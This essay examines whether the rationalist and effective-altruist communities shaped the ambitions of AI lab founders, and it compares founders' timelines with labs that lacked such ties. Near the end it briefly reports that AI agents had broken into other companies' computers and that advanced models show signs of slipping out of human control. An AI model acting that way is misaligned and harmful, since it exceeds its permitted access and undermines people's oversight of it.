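Zack M. Davis's question to Cade Metz is the hardest one for anyone who thinks the older culture was enough to produce this ambition. Kurzweil was more famous than Yudkowsky, offered a more attractive future and had been promoting it for longer.

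In the August 2025 letter, Davis recalls writing at seventeen that dreams of a technological utopia were a lot like religious stories of salvation, only more plausible. He thinks educated people normally react to Kurzweil this way. Davis suspects that Yudkowsky got past this reaction by first writing the Sequences, rather than by being much more charismatic than Kurzweil. The Sequences taught readers that they could assign a probability to something that had never happened, such as an AI catastrophe, just as a forecaster gives a 70% chance of sunshine. A programmer who accepted this could discuss superintelligence as a matter of odds and evidence without feeling that he had joined a religion.

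Davis has some evidence from the Singularity Summit, the conference where Hassabis met Thiel. Kurzweil's Singularity University bought the Summit's name from Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, and Davis remarks that nobody has heard of it since. Kurzweil's fame evidently wasn't enough to keep the conference important. But he had helped start it, and his fame presumably drew part of the audience while the institute ran it.

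The order of events is a problem for Davis's answer. Thiel, who later funded DeepMind, was already funding the institute when Yudkowsky began the Sequences, so they can't explain how Yudkowsky won him over. They may still explain why Brockman ran a reading group and why so many young researchers later joined the labs.

Michael Vassar gave a different answer, which he called speculation. He said that warnings of doom gain an audience faster than correct predictions do. This reasonably explains Yudkowsky's fame in 2025, when he had just published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and an advertisement for the book stood beside a highway in San Francisco. It explains less well his influence on people who build AI, since anyone who fully accepts the warning ought to stop building.

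A warning about superintelligence can still motivate people to build it if it suggests that the outcome depends on who builds it first. In Kurzweil's account, superintelligence arrives because computing power keeps growing, whatever any particular person does. Yudkowsky told his readers that the first superintelligence would decide everything and that careless people would get it wrong. Someone who believed the first claim and thought himself more careful than his rivals had a reason to start a laboratory. Musk and Altman reasoned much like this about Google, and the Amodeis' departure from OpenAI fits the pattern too. However, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made a similar case, so they could have learned it from him instead of Yudkowsky.

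Davis and Vassar also underrate the influence of Kurzweil, whose book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* influenced Legg and Shivon Zilis. Google hired Kurzweil in 2012, little more than a year before it bought DeepMind. According to Torres, Larry Page hired him personally. Page may have done so because they already agreed, but either way Kurzweil had the attention of one of the few people who could pay for large-scale AGI research.

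Kurzweil's influence is also much harder to trace. Reading a bestseller doesn't involve joining anything, so a biographer learns about it only if the reader mentions it. Yudkowsky's readers posted under their own names, attended meetings, shared houses and took jobs at organisations that kept records. A count of documented ties will therefore make Yudkowsky look more important than Kurzweil even if they persuaded equal numbers of future AI researchers.

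### The community as a channel

Kurzweil and Yudkowsky also influenced people in different ways. Kurzweil mostly gave people beliefs, and many other writers were offering similar ones. Yudkowsky and his colleagues gave believers a way to find one another, along with donors, conferences and eventually jobs. The rationalist community came out of the older culture by way of the Extropians, and that culture may then have affected AI through it.

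In a study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser examined a collection of individual forecasts of human-level AI and found that about 70% came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a "tight-knit group of futurists" that emerged in the 1990s, and people interviewed in 2011 and 2012 by the blogger Alexander Kruel, who published the interviews on LessWrong. Between the pioneers' disappointment and the deep learning boom, a small and closely connected group seems to have made a large share of the published predictions.

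Publishing a forecast is different from wanting to build AGI, though. Hassabis had wanted to build it since his teens, but he would not have appeared in a collection of published forecasts. Films, novels and Kurzweil's books also reached millions of people who had never heard of the Extropians. A future founder could have picked up these beliefs from many sources, so removing one would probably have made little difference.

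An AGI company had far fewer ways to raise money in 2010. The idea that both come from the same culture is therefore strongest in explaining why the founders wanted to build superhuman machines, while the rationalist community's causal role is clearest in how some of them were able to start.

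## What did the founders want before they met the rationalists?

If the founders of the AI labs got their ambition from the older technical culture, they should have had it before they met any rationalists or effective altruists. Most of them seem to have been interested in AI before then. It is harder to show that they already wanted to build AGI, and harder still to show that they already feared it.

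Most of the evidence comes from interviews that the founders gave after they became famous. A few earlier records survive, and in Musk's case they don't quite match what he said later.

### Hassabis

In 2002, eight years before DeepMind opened, the German games magazine GameStar profiled Hassabis as a 25-year-old games designer who had worked on the AI of the creatures in *Black & White* and now wanted to simulate an entire state in a strategy game. He was therefore already working on AI of a kind, but game characters mostly followed rules that programmers wrote for them, and making them convincing is a much more modest goal than building AGI.

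Demis Hassabis's doctorate is better evidence of his early interest in AI. In 2005 he began studying neuroscience at University College London, hoping that real brains would provide clues for AI, according to Climateer Invest's *Google's Intelligence Designer* (2014), a repost of a magazine article. His games company had failed, so he needed something new to do anyway. But neuroscience was an odd choice for someone who only wanted to make better games, and he began the doctorate four years before he met Shane Legg, his first known link to Yudkowsky's circle.

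Hassabis also says that when he was at Cambridge in the 1990s, he thought his teachers' idea of AI was too narrow. LGT, a private bank, quotes him recalling in 2015 that he told his friends during a lecture, "We shouldn't listen to this, they're brainwashing us." He said the lecturer overheard and told him not to come if he thought he knew everything. The story is plausible, though it also flatters him.

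In *Demis Hassabis*, the blogger Kim associates Hassabis with Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* series, and *Ender's Game*, a novel about a boy genius who has to save humanity. But tianpan.co reports that Hassabis read *Ender's Game* midway through his doctorate, at about thirty, and felt that somebody had written a book about him. By then he had already changed careers, so the novel can't have given him his ambition. According to *Book review*, Mallaby's biography also describes a quite different motive, in which Hassabis sees himself as a pure scientist who wants to understand reality better than Newton and Einstein did.

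Hassabis made his first well-known public statement that he wanted to build AGI at the Singularity Summit in August 2010. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes him walking on stage, starting to say what he hoped to build, and pausing before he said "AGI". He could have picked up the term from Legg. But his talk was titled "A systems neuroscience approach to building AGI" (DeepMind, 2019), and he had been preparing for that approach since 2005. He found an investor through the Summit, but it does not seem to have changed his aim.

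### Musk

Musk has often described what he thought about as a student in the early 1990s, and his list has grown. In June 2008 he told an interviewer for The Henry Ford museum that he had asked himself which problems would most affect humanity's future (*Transcript of a Video Oral History Interview with Elon Musk*, 2009). The three he considered most important were the internet, sustainable energy and space exploration. Wharton Magazine printed the same three in 2010, and he repeated them in 2013 to Sal Khan, the founder of an online school, in a conversation that VoiceTube transcribed.

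By March 2015, Musk's list had grown from three items to five. Business Insider's *5 things Elon Musk believed would change the future of humanity* quotes him telling the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson that the fourth was AI and the fifth was rewriting human genes. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Musk's own public warnings about AI both date from 2014, after the last of these three-item lists and before the first list of five.

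The two versions can be reconciled. Musk told Tyson that he had wanted to work on only three of the five, so he may have left out AI and genetics when people asked about his companies. But in 2008 he also said that he hadn't expected to have anything to do with space, so the shorter list was not just a list of career plans. He probably did think about AI as a student, like many physics students who read science fiction, and gave it a larger place in the story once it worried him. The story then became part of his reputation. Altman (2016) opened the interview *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* by reminding Musk that he had "famously" named five problems. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer told the jury that Musk had worried since college about computers becoming smarter than people, according to *Elon Musk Testifies That He Started OpenAI to Prevent a ‘Terminator Outcome’*. The lawyer had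 a motive to say this, because it supported the argument that Musk founded OpenAI out of conviction.

Even the longer list doesn't show that Musk wanted to build AGI. He described AI as something that would happen to humanity, and told Tyson he had thought only the other three subjects would "definitely be positive". If he remembered this correctly, he had doubts about AI before he had any plans to work on it.

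Fortune (2026) reported that Musk used *Star Trek* and *The Terminator* in court to illustrate the good and bad outcomes of AI. His worries in 2016 differed from Yudkowsky's. He told Altman that he was less concerned about an AI developing a will of its own right away than about somebody misusing it or a dictator stealing it. His preferred solution was to connect people's brains to AI so closely that they merged with it, an old transhumanist hope.

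Musk's recommendation of Bostrom's book in August 2014 is the first clear record of his contact with writing from these communities. He had worked with Peter Thiel at PayPal, so he could have heard of the Singularity Institute much earlier, but there seems to be no record that he did. After reading Bostrom he became far more active. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports his testimony that he warned President Obama in 2015 and talked about AI safety to anyone who would listen, until his brother told him it was a buzzkill.

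### Altman

Altman's early interest in AI is the least clear. According to a note under his 2016 interview with Musk, he studied computer science at Stanford and worked in its AI lab. He then left to start Loopt, a company whose app let people share their location. Y Combinator's *Sam Altman on How to Build the Future* (2016) places Loopt in the first group of companies the firm funded, in summer 2005. Altman may have worked in the lab because he hoped to build thinking machines, or just because he wanted research experience. He seems to have done little about AI for most of the next decade.

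In early 2015 Altman wrote in two blog posts that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He recommended Bostrom's book and thanked the people who had read his drafts, including Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI. So Altman was discussing the subject with leading figures from both communities about three months before he proposed an AI lab to Musk.

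Altman doesn't appear to credit any childhood book or film, though he did credit Yudkowsky in his half-joking 2023 tweet. He now remembers the early years as relaxed. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a July 2026 interview in which he said that a decade earlier he and his colleagues talked about superintelligence over lunch without expecting to see it themselves. That is hard to reconcile with the alarm in his 2015 posts, which are better evidence of what he was willing to say then. Of the six founders, Altman provides the least support for the common-origin explanation, mostly because so little is known about what he wanted before 2014.

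### Brockman

Brockman's ambition came from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, which is older than any of the communities. In *My path to OpenAI*, a blog post written about a year after he left Stripe, Brockman says that he started programming seriously in a gap year after high school. He had read Turing's paper and liked the idea of code that could understand something its author did not. He wrote a chatbot that could discuss the weather convincingly, but found no technique that would take it further and gave up. Society for Science's *Greg Brockman* lists him in a 2007 competition for high school students, so he probably wrote the chatbot in 2007 or 2008.

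Brockman gave more detail in Stratechery's 2026 *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He was most impressed by the proposal in Turing's paper to build a "child machine" and teach it with rewards and punishments, instead of writing down rules for every situation. When he got to Harvard, he asked his professors for AI research to do. They showed him programs that analysed sentences with hand-written grammar, and he decided this was not what Turing had meant.

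He then left AI alone for years. He studied programming languages, dropped out to join Stripe in 2010, and stayed until 2015. In the Stratechery interview he gives two reasons for coming back. One was the success of deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers. After AlexNet in 2012, he kept seeing new uses of it on Hacker News, a site where programmers share links. The other was his weekly reading group at Stripe on AI safety, which he says was "more philosophy at the time". The earlier blog post doesn't mention the reading group, but it gives his life's goal as "safe human-level AI". He had already wanted human-level AI at 18, at the time of the chatbot, and probably added "safe" because of what he read at Stripe.

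Brockman's friends also helped him return to AI. He asked Amodei and Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, how to learn about deep learning. He found that some of his cleverest college friends, including Paul Christiano, were working on AI, which he took as a strong signal. Amodei, Olah and Christiano were all at the dinner in July 2015 where Altman, Musk, Sutskever and Brockman discussed starting a lab. Amodei and Christiano already had ties to effective altruism or soon would, so the community helped him return to the field, though it hadn't given him the ambition. He might have described them simply as the smartest people he knew, and the common-origin explanation doesn't require their ties to the community to have mattered.

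### Amodei and Sutskever

Unlike most of the founders, Amodei was following GiveWell years before he worked on AI. He was following it in 2007 or 2008, and he started working on AI when he joined Baidu in late 2014, as he says in Fridman's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. In between, he was a physicist studying the brain. He won a prize in 2011 for his thesis on neural circuits, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei*.

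Dario Amodei does claim an older interest in intelligence. He remembers ignoring the internet boom as a boy in San Francisco and preferring mathematics and science fiction. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin 2017), an interview for 80,000 Hours, he said he had been thinking about how intelligence works for quite a while and had expected to learn about it from the brain. By the time he finished his research training, AI was working much better, and building intelligence seemed a better way to understand it. More recently he has stressed medicine. NDTV reports from a later interview that he had begun to despair that biology was too complicated for people to understand when AlexNet caught his attention. In The Singju Post's transcript of that interview, he recalls thinking that AI might be the solution to the problems of biology.

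None of these accounts mentions effective altruism. But Amodei told Wiblin that AI offered more "leverage" than biology, because people could do so much good both by making it work and by making it safe. Effective altruists choose careers by this kind of reasoning, and Amodei had been reading GiveWell for about seven years when he changed fields. Physicists also like to look for the most general problem, though, so we can't tell from his wording where the reasoning came from.

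Amodei told Wiblin that he saw no reason in principle why AGI could not destroy humanity, as Bostrom feared, but he disagreed with people at MIRI who thought this was the default outcome, or that preventing it required solving some extremely hard mathematical problem. He thought there might be a better than even chance that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as it got closer, and compared safety research to installing a fire alarm. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017), an effective altruist's notes on a talk with him that month, reports his view that the most valuable safety research also helps with present-day problems. Amodei had been close to the movement for years by then, so these conversations can't show what he believed before.

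Sutskever's motives before 2015 are poorly documented. He was one of Hinton's students and helped build AlexNet, which is enough to explain his interest in neural networks without rationalist influence, but a researcher could do that work without wanting AGI. His first known contact with the rationalists was at the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015. Brockman remembers that at the dinner that July, Sutskever kept the discussion realistic by explaining what current systems could and couldn't do.

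### The dates compared

Hinton, who founded none of the labs, appears in the last row for comparison.

| | Earliest evidence of interest in AI | First documented contact with rationalists, effective altruists or their close associates | Earliest evidence of concern about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | 2002, game AI; 2005, doctorate to find clues for AI | 2009, meets Legg | 2012, conversation with Musk |
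| Musk | early 1990s, as recalled from 2015 on; 2012, conversation with Hassabis | August 2014, recommends *Superintelligence* | August 2014, compares AI with nuclear weapons |
| Altman | by 2005, works in Stanford's AI lab | early 2015, thanks Karnofsky and Muehlhauser | early 2015, in the same blog posts |
| Brockman | 2007 or 2008, chatbot, as recalled about 2016 | between 2010 and 2015, reading group | between 2010 and 2015, reading group |
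| Sutskever | by 2012, AlexNet | January 2015, Puerto Rico conference | January 2016, email about a hard takeoff |
| Amodei | late 2014, joins Baidu | 2007 or 2008, follows GiveWell | by 2016, co-writes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
| Hinton | by 1983, promotes neural networks | 2015, conversation with Bostrom | 2015, doubts about control; 2023, public warning |

Hassabis, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were interested in AI before their first known contact with these communities. So was Musk, if he remembers correctly. The common-origin explanation predicts this, but only Hassabis and Brockman left much evidence that they wanted machines with general intelligence.

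There is no dated evidence that any of the six founders believed AI could be catastrophic before their first contact with the rationalists. For Altman and Brockman, this belief and the contact appear together, in the same blog posts and the same reading group. The founders may therefore have already had their ambitions for AI, but learned to fear it, or at least learned the arguments for fearing it, from Bostrom, Yudkowsky and their readers.

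The dates could be misleading, though. Hardly anyone asked these men about AI before 2012, so there would be no record of a private fear. Neural networks also improved dramatically in the same few years, so someone who already found dangerous AI plausible might have started to worry in 2014 whether or not he had read Bostrom.

### Hinton's change of mind

Hinton worked on neural networks for about four decades before he became known for fearing them. In *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, Wright (2026) remembers him as an energetic advocate of an unpopular method. Most researchers at the time wanted machines to reason by manipulating symbols, while Hinton wanted networks modelled loosely on the brain. Wright doubts that even Hinton understood then where this would lead, and thinks he took decades to fully grasp its implications.

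Zack Davis (ZMD) cited Hinton when he argued to Cade Metz that the fear of AI doesn't simply come from rationalists. Metz had broken the story of Hinton's departure from Google, but he didn't say where he thought Hinton's fear came from.

Hinton's own account mostly supports Davis. When he left Google in 2023, he told Metz that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further. He changed his mind because the new language models had become so capable. He also came to think digital networks have an advantage over brains, since many copies of one model can learn different things and share what they learn.

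But Hinton had met the argument before. In 2015 *The New Yorker* reported a conversation between him and Bostrom. Hinton already doubted that people could control something more intelligent than themselves, but he expected no such machine before 2070. He said he kept working because the prospect of discovery was too sweet. Legg's prediction that AGI would arrive much sooner hadn't convinced him either. He had known people from these circles for years, but he didn't share their urgency until working models persuaded him.

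Hinton's case shows that a person can come to fear AI without help from the rationalists, but it is less useful for explaining the founders, who were alarmed eight years earlier. In 2015 Hinton understood the technology better than Musk, Altman or Brockman did, and what he knew did not convince him that the danger was close. The founders had much less technical evidence to go on, so somebody's arguments had probably convinced them, and the arguments they are known to have read were Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's.

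### What an early interest can't explain

Hassabis told Acumen that his career makes sense in light of a long-standing ambition to create something like DeepMind, but successful people tend to describe their lives as if they had followed a plan. If his games company had prospered, the same childhood of chess and programming would have explained his becoming a great games designer just as well. According to Penguin Random House (2026), Mallaby also drew on rivals and on Mustafa Suleyman, Hassabis's estranged co-founder. These critics can correct an account of the company more easily than an account of what Hassabis privately wanted as a student.

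The founders' reading was not unusual either. Turing's paper is one of the most famous in computer science, and *Ender's Game* has sold millions of copies. Nobody has counted the readers who were just as inspired but did not go on to work on AI.

Even a real early ambition doesn't explain why someone started a company when they did. Brockman built his chatbot about eight years before OpenAI was founded. Altman spent a decade on other things after leaving Stanford's lab, and Musk spent about twenty years on the internet, rockets and cars after he supposedly put AI on his list. Their interest in AI lay dormant until something made it look urgent or possible. Brockman and Amodei both mention AlexNet, and Altman's first email to Musk was about Google. The rationalist community's warnings reached OpenAI's founders at about the same time as both, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

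Hassabis is the exception, because he committed to AGI in 2010, before neural networks were impressive and before Google was buying AI companies. The rationalists influenced his ambition less than any other founder's, but he was also the one who most needed the investor he met through them.

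## What happened where the rationalists had little presence?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had some help from rationalists or effective altruists. Comparing them with organisations that had little such help is one way to judge how much it mattered. Google Brain, Meta's AI laboratory, Nvidia, Baidu and Alibaba were all working on large neural networks before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and none of them seems to have had founders or early funders from these communities. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese companies that now compete with the American labs, opened only in 2023.

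These organisations had a few ties to the rationalists. Dario Amodei worked at Baidu and then at Google Brain, where he and Chris Olah helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but neither man ran either laboratory.

### What they built and what they wanted

| | Built before ChatGPT | Stated aim before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | The transformer (2017); the chatbots Meena (2020) and LaMDA (2021); PaLM, 540 billion parameters (2022) | Make machines intelligent and improve people's lives | Merged with DeepMind in April 2023; the combined lab aims at AGI |
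| Meta | BlenderBot, 9.4 billion parameters (2020); OPT, 175 billion (2022) | Understand intelligence and make machines much more intelligent | Llama models from 2023; general intelligence as a goal from 2024, superintelligence from 2025 |
| Nvidia | Chips and software for training; with Microsoft, a model with 530 billion parameters (2021) | Faster computing for its customers | Supplies chips to most of the leading labs |
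| Baidu | PLATO-XL, a chatbot with 11 billion parameters (2021); ERNIE 3.0 Titan, 260 billion (2021) | Better search, speech recognition and self-driving cars | Ernie Bot (March 2023) |
| Alibaba | M6, 10 trillion parameters, few of them active at once (2021) | Better online shopping and cloud services | Qwen models from 2023; AGI as its main goal from 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Nothing; its parent company had about 10,000 AI chips | None | AGI, from its founding in May 2023 |
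| Moonshot | Nothing | None | AGI; Kimi models from 2023 |

Some people at these companies had larger ambitions than the table shows. In 2000 Larry Page said that artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google. In March 2015 Robin Li, the head of Baidu, proposed a national AI project called China Brain and compared it to the Apollo programme. Two months later, Sam Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Elon Musk.

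They had this ambition but seldom feared AI. Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google Brain and was then Baidu's chief scientist, said in 2015 that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars.

Most of the record in the table is poor evidence of what would have happened without the three labs, because these organisations could see what OpenAI was doing. The giant models from Nvidia, Baidu and Alibaba appeared about a year and a half after GPT-3, and Meta built OPT to match GPT-3. After ChatGPT, companies openly imitated OpenAI. Yu Lili interviewed DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in the month the company opened (*The Madness of High-Flyer*, 2023). Liang expected both large companies and start-ups to have their own language models by the following year, because OpenAI was leading the way and the methods were in published papers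 and code.

The work these organisations did before GPT-3 appeared in May 2020 is therefore the most independent evidence available about large language models. It includes the transformer, Baidu's study of scaling and Google's first large chatbot. It isn't fully independent, because GPT-2 had appeared in 2019.

Some of the later work was original. Most Chinese companies had been building on the design of Meta's Llama, but DeepSeek developed a new form of attention, the mechanism that passes information between words in a transformer. According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of a second interview with Liang, the new form needs 5% to 13% of the memory that the usual form does. Companies outside these communities could clearly improve the technology once they knew it worked. Google provides the best evidence on whether they would have bet on it first.

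### Google's unreleased chatbots

In January 2020 Google Brain described a chatbot called Meena in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020). The team trained a network with 2.6 billion parameters to predict the next word in public social media conversations. They used 341 gigabytes of text, more than eight times as much as OpenAI had used for GPT-2.

Meena's developers asked people whether each of its replies made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. They asked the second question because "I don't know" makes sense almost anywhere. The average of the two scores was 86% for replies written by people and 79% for the full version of Meena, 23 percentage points higher than the existing chatbots they tested.

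Adiwardana and colleagues at Google also found that the better a version of Meena predicted the next word, the more human its conversation seemed. In the same month, OpenAI's scaling laws paper showed how much larger a model had to be to predict better. Together, these results implied that a larger model would make a more convincing chatbot.

Facebook's researchers had some doubts about the scores. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) points out that Google employees had held the test conversations and knew which chatbot they were talking to, since some opened with "Hi Meena!" Facebook released its own chatbot, BlenderBot, in April 2020 and let other researchers download it, whereas Google did not share Meena. BlenderBot came in three sizes, from 90 million to 9.4 billion parameters, according to *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022), a survey of the field.

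In May 2021 Google announced LaMDA, the successor to Meena, and demonstrated it by having it converse as the planet Pluto. *LaMDA* (2022) reports that the largest version had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena, and that Google trained it on 1.56 trillion words, nearly 40 times as many. Training took about 58 days on 1,024 of Google's own chips.

Google also used human ratings to improve LaMDA, though not through reinforcement learning. It trained LaMDA on those ratings to score several possible replies of its own, discard the unsafe ones and choose the best of the rest. Google had found another way to make a chatbot better behaved about a year before ChatGPT.

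Google had reasons for withholding its chatbots that did not depend on a fear of superintelligence. In January 2020 it said it was not releasing Meena because it had not solved the problems of safety and bias. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that Daniel De Freitas, the lead author of the Meena paper, and Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, pressed the company for a public release. Executives refused, at least once saying that the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told employees that a chatbot's wrong answers would put Google's reputation at far more risk than a start-up's. Google also earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, which a chatbot might make less useful.

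De Freitas and Shazeer left Google in 2021 and started Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT. Google let a limited number of people try LaMDA in August 2022, and Meta put a new version of BlenderBot online that month for anyone in the United States. The public could therefore have had something like ChatGPT quite soon from a company outside the three labs.

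However, none of these chatbots started a race. Character.AI mainly offered conversation with invented characters, and Meta's chatbot was unimpressive. ChatGPT could write essays and computer code, which made it useful to far more people. Google had models that could probably have done much of this, but its executives saw little reason to hurry until ChatGPT came out. Less than four months later, in March 2023, Google opened Bard, a chatbot built on a smaller version of LaMDA.

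Google's caution had been reasonable. When Google announced Bard in February, an advertisement showed the chatbot making a mistake about a space telescope, and its parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

Google is a doubtful example of a company without rationalist influence because it had owned DeepMind since 2014. DeepMind might have made Google's leaders more willing to spend money on AI or more interested in AGI. But Google was already investing heavily in neural networks before it bought DeepMind. It opened Google Brain in 2011 and bought Geoffrey Hinton's start-up in 2013. Everyone who wrote the Meena paper worked at Google Brain. Without DeepMind, Google would very likely still have built Meena, though perhaps with a smaller budget. LaMDA is harder to judge because it also came after GPT-3.

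### Do China and Huang show how people would otherwise talk about AI?

The *Times* essay that Ara republished uses China and Nvidia's Jensen Huang to suggest that companies without rationalist ties would have talked about AI more calmly. Huang gave further support to the essay's description of him at a conference in September 2026, when he rejected the idea that people must choose between safety and innovation.

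But *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, attributes Nvidia's opposition to its wish to protect demand for chips. It also casts equal suspicion on the warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic, which could lead to safety checks that only the richest companies can afford. If commercial interests explain both Nvidia's position and these warnings, LessWrong had little influence on either.

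Mark Zuckerberg is a better comparison than Huang because his company trains its own models and says it wants to build superintelligence. Yet Fang (2026), in *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？*, lists him with Huang among those who think people exaggerate the danger. His case suggests that a lab can pursue superintelligence without sharing the rationalists' fear of it. But Zuckerberg made general intelligence an explicit goal only in 2024, after OpenAI's success, so his case doesn't show that Meta would have adopted this ambition without that success.

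In *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, Parekh (2026) collected the essays in which heads of American labs discuss what could go wrong, and found no equivalent from Chinese labs. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, offers one explanation in Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*. He says Americans interpret every new result as evidence about whether AGI is close, whereas China's leaders see AI as something that can improve many industries. Jordan Schneider, who edits ChinaTalk, thinks Western developers talk as they do because of the science fiction they read when young. His explanation fits the view that rationalism and modern AI development come from the same culture, and it accounts for the contrast with China without relying on Yudkowsky's influence.

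Chinese founders also have reasons to be careful about what they say in public, whatever they believe. They depend on a government that wants AI to help the economy, and they may not want to be the first to tell officials that their product could kill everyone.

### What Chinese developers want

DeepSeek is the clearest example of a Chinese company that wants to build AGI. When Yu asked Liang in 2023 whether he was building a general model or one for finance, Liang answered, "We're going to do AGI." He said his motive was curiosity. ChinaTalk notes that DeepSeek's mission statement mentions neither safety nor what AGI could mean for humanity.

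Liang was interested in AI before ChatGPT came out. Yu writes that in 2008, as a student at Zhejiang University, Liang was convinced that AI would change the world. He later founded High-Flyer, an investment fund that trades by computer. In 2021 it spent about 1 billion yuan (roughly $155 million) on a supercomputer with around 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips, more than Anthropic raised in its first funding round that year. Liang said that a few chips would have been enough for investing alone, and that he bought the rest mainly because he was curious about what AI could do.

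Liang's purchase suggests that a rich person with no known ties to these communities could spend heavily on AI for its own sake. Like the founders of DeepMind and Anthropic, he found that venture capitalists wanted to sell their stakes too soon for his kind of research, but he could fund it himself.

OpenAI influenced him, though. He told Yu that GPT-3 had made the direction clear in 2020, and High-Flyer started hiring for its new laboratory only after ChatGPT became popular. He defended his unprofitable plan by saying that OpenAI's first investors had not thought about returns either. If the rationalists helped create OpenAI, they may also have contributed indirectly to DeepSeek.

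Liang's aim seems not to have changed since. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* summarises remarks he reportedly made to investors in May 2026. In The Low Down's translation, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, he says each model should first help DeepSeek build the next one, because "that's the fastest route to AGI". DeepSeek has not officially confirmed the transcript, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026), but the remarks are consistent with what Liang said on the record in 2023 and 2024.

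Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, also names AGI as its goal, and that Chinese firms take the idea more seriously than most people believe. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, came fourth among 189 models in one independent ranking (Zhou, 2026, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*). *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese lab Z.ai, regards AI that improves itself as a critical path to AGI but warns that it would create new risks for human oversight.

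jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Alibaba is an exception, since its chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the eventual goal in September 2025. But the distinction could explain some of the calm. Someone who expects machines to become about as capable as people has less to fear than someone who expects them to go far beyond that. Chorzempa suggests another reason: Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers and think they can use the American labs' work on alignment.

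The essay in Ara was therefore partly right about China. Developers there have talked less about catastrophe, but several want AGI as much as Altman or Amodei does and don't see it as just another product to share and sell.

### The *Qiushi* essay

Two months after the *Times* essay appeared, *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published a warning about AI that clearly came from outside the rationalist community. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the difficulties of governing AI, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of slipping out of human control. Qing Yuan also warned that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival.

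According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. But it is a single sentence in a long essay. Qing Yuan also discusses forged recordings of politicians, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons, and devotes much more space to the gap between rich and poor countries and to slow, poorly coordinated international rule-making. Qing Yuan wants AI to remain under human control but doesn't call for slower development. Some Chinese readers think the term for "intelligence explosion" means something looser, like a burst of progress. The essay may also reflect the journal's opinion more than a change in government policy.

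The sentence was deliberate, however. Eleven days later, the journal's website reissued the part of the essay containing it as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026). Chinese officials had been preparing for some of these risks before the essay appeared, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

The essay weakens the claim that people who talk about AI and extinction must have got the idea from rationalists, but it doesn't show that the Chinese worry arose independently. In 2024 three prominent scholars at Tsinghua University, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, warned with Bengio, Hinton and colleagues that people could irreversibly lose control of AI (*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*). Yu Huashen's column for Chinese readers, *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (2026), takes its definition of existential risk directly from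 Bostrom's institute at Oxford. But Huxiu traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to I. J. Good's 1965 paper, which long predates any of these communities.

Events may also have mattered more than either source. Qing Yuan refers to signs in existing models, and by November 2026 AI agents had broken into other companies' computers. Hinton became alarmed in a similar way, when the technology changed his mind about an argument he had known for years.

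### Techniques, timing and talk

The comparison is strong evidence against the claim that modern AI needed the rationalists for its techniques. Google had the transformer and a convincing chatbot before GPT-3, and Baidu had found that models improve predictably with scale. RLHF is the most likely exception, but Google's filtering of LaMDA's replies suggests that companies would have had some alternative.

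The evidence on timing is more mixed. Google had the researchers, the chips and a working chatbot, but it waited. OpenAI was willing to release a product that could embarrass it, and to train GPT-3 before anyone had shown that a model that large would be useful. A start-up with no connection to these communities might have taken the same risks, as Character.AI did with its chatbots. But Character.AI's founders had gained their expertise at Google, and they released their product two years after OpenAI had shown with GPT-3 what large models could do.

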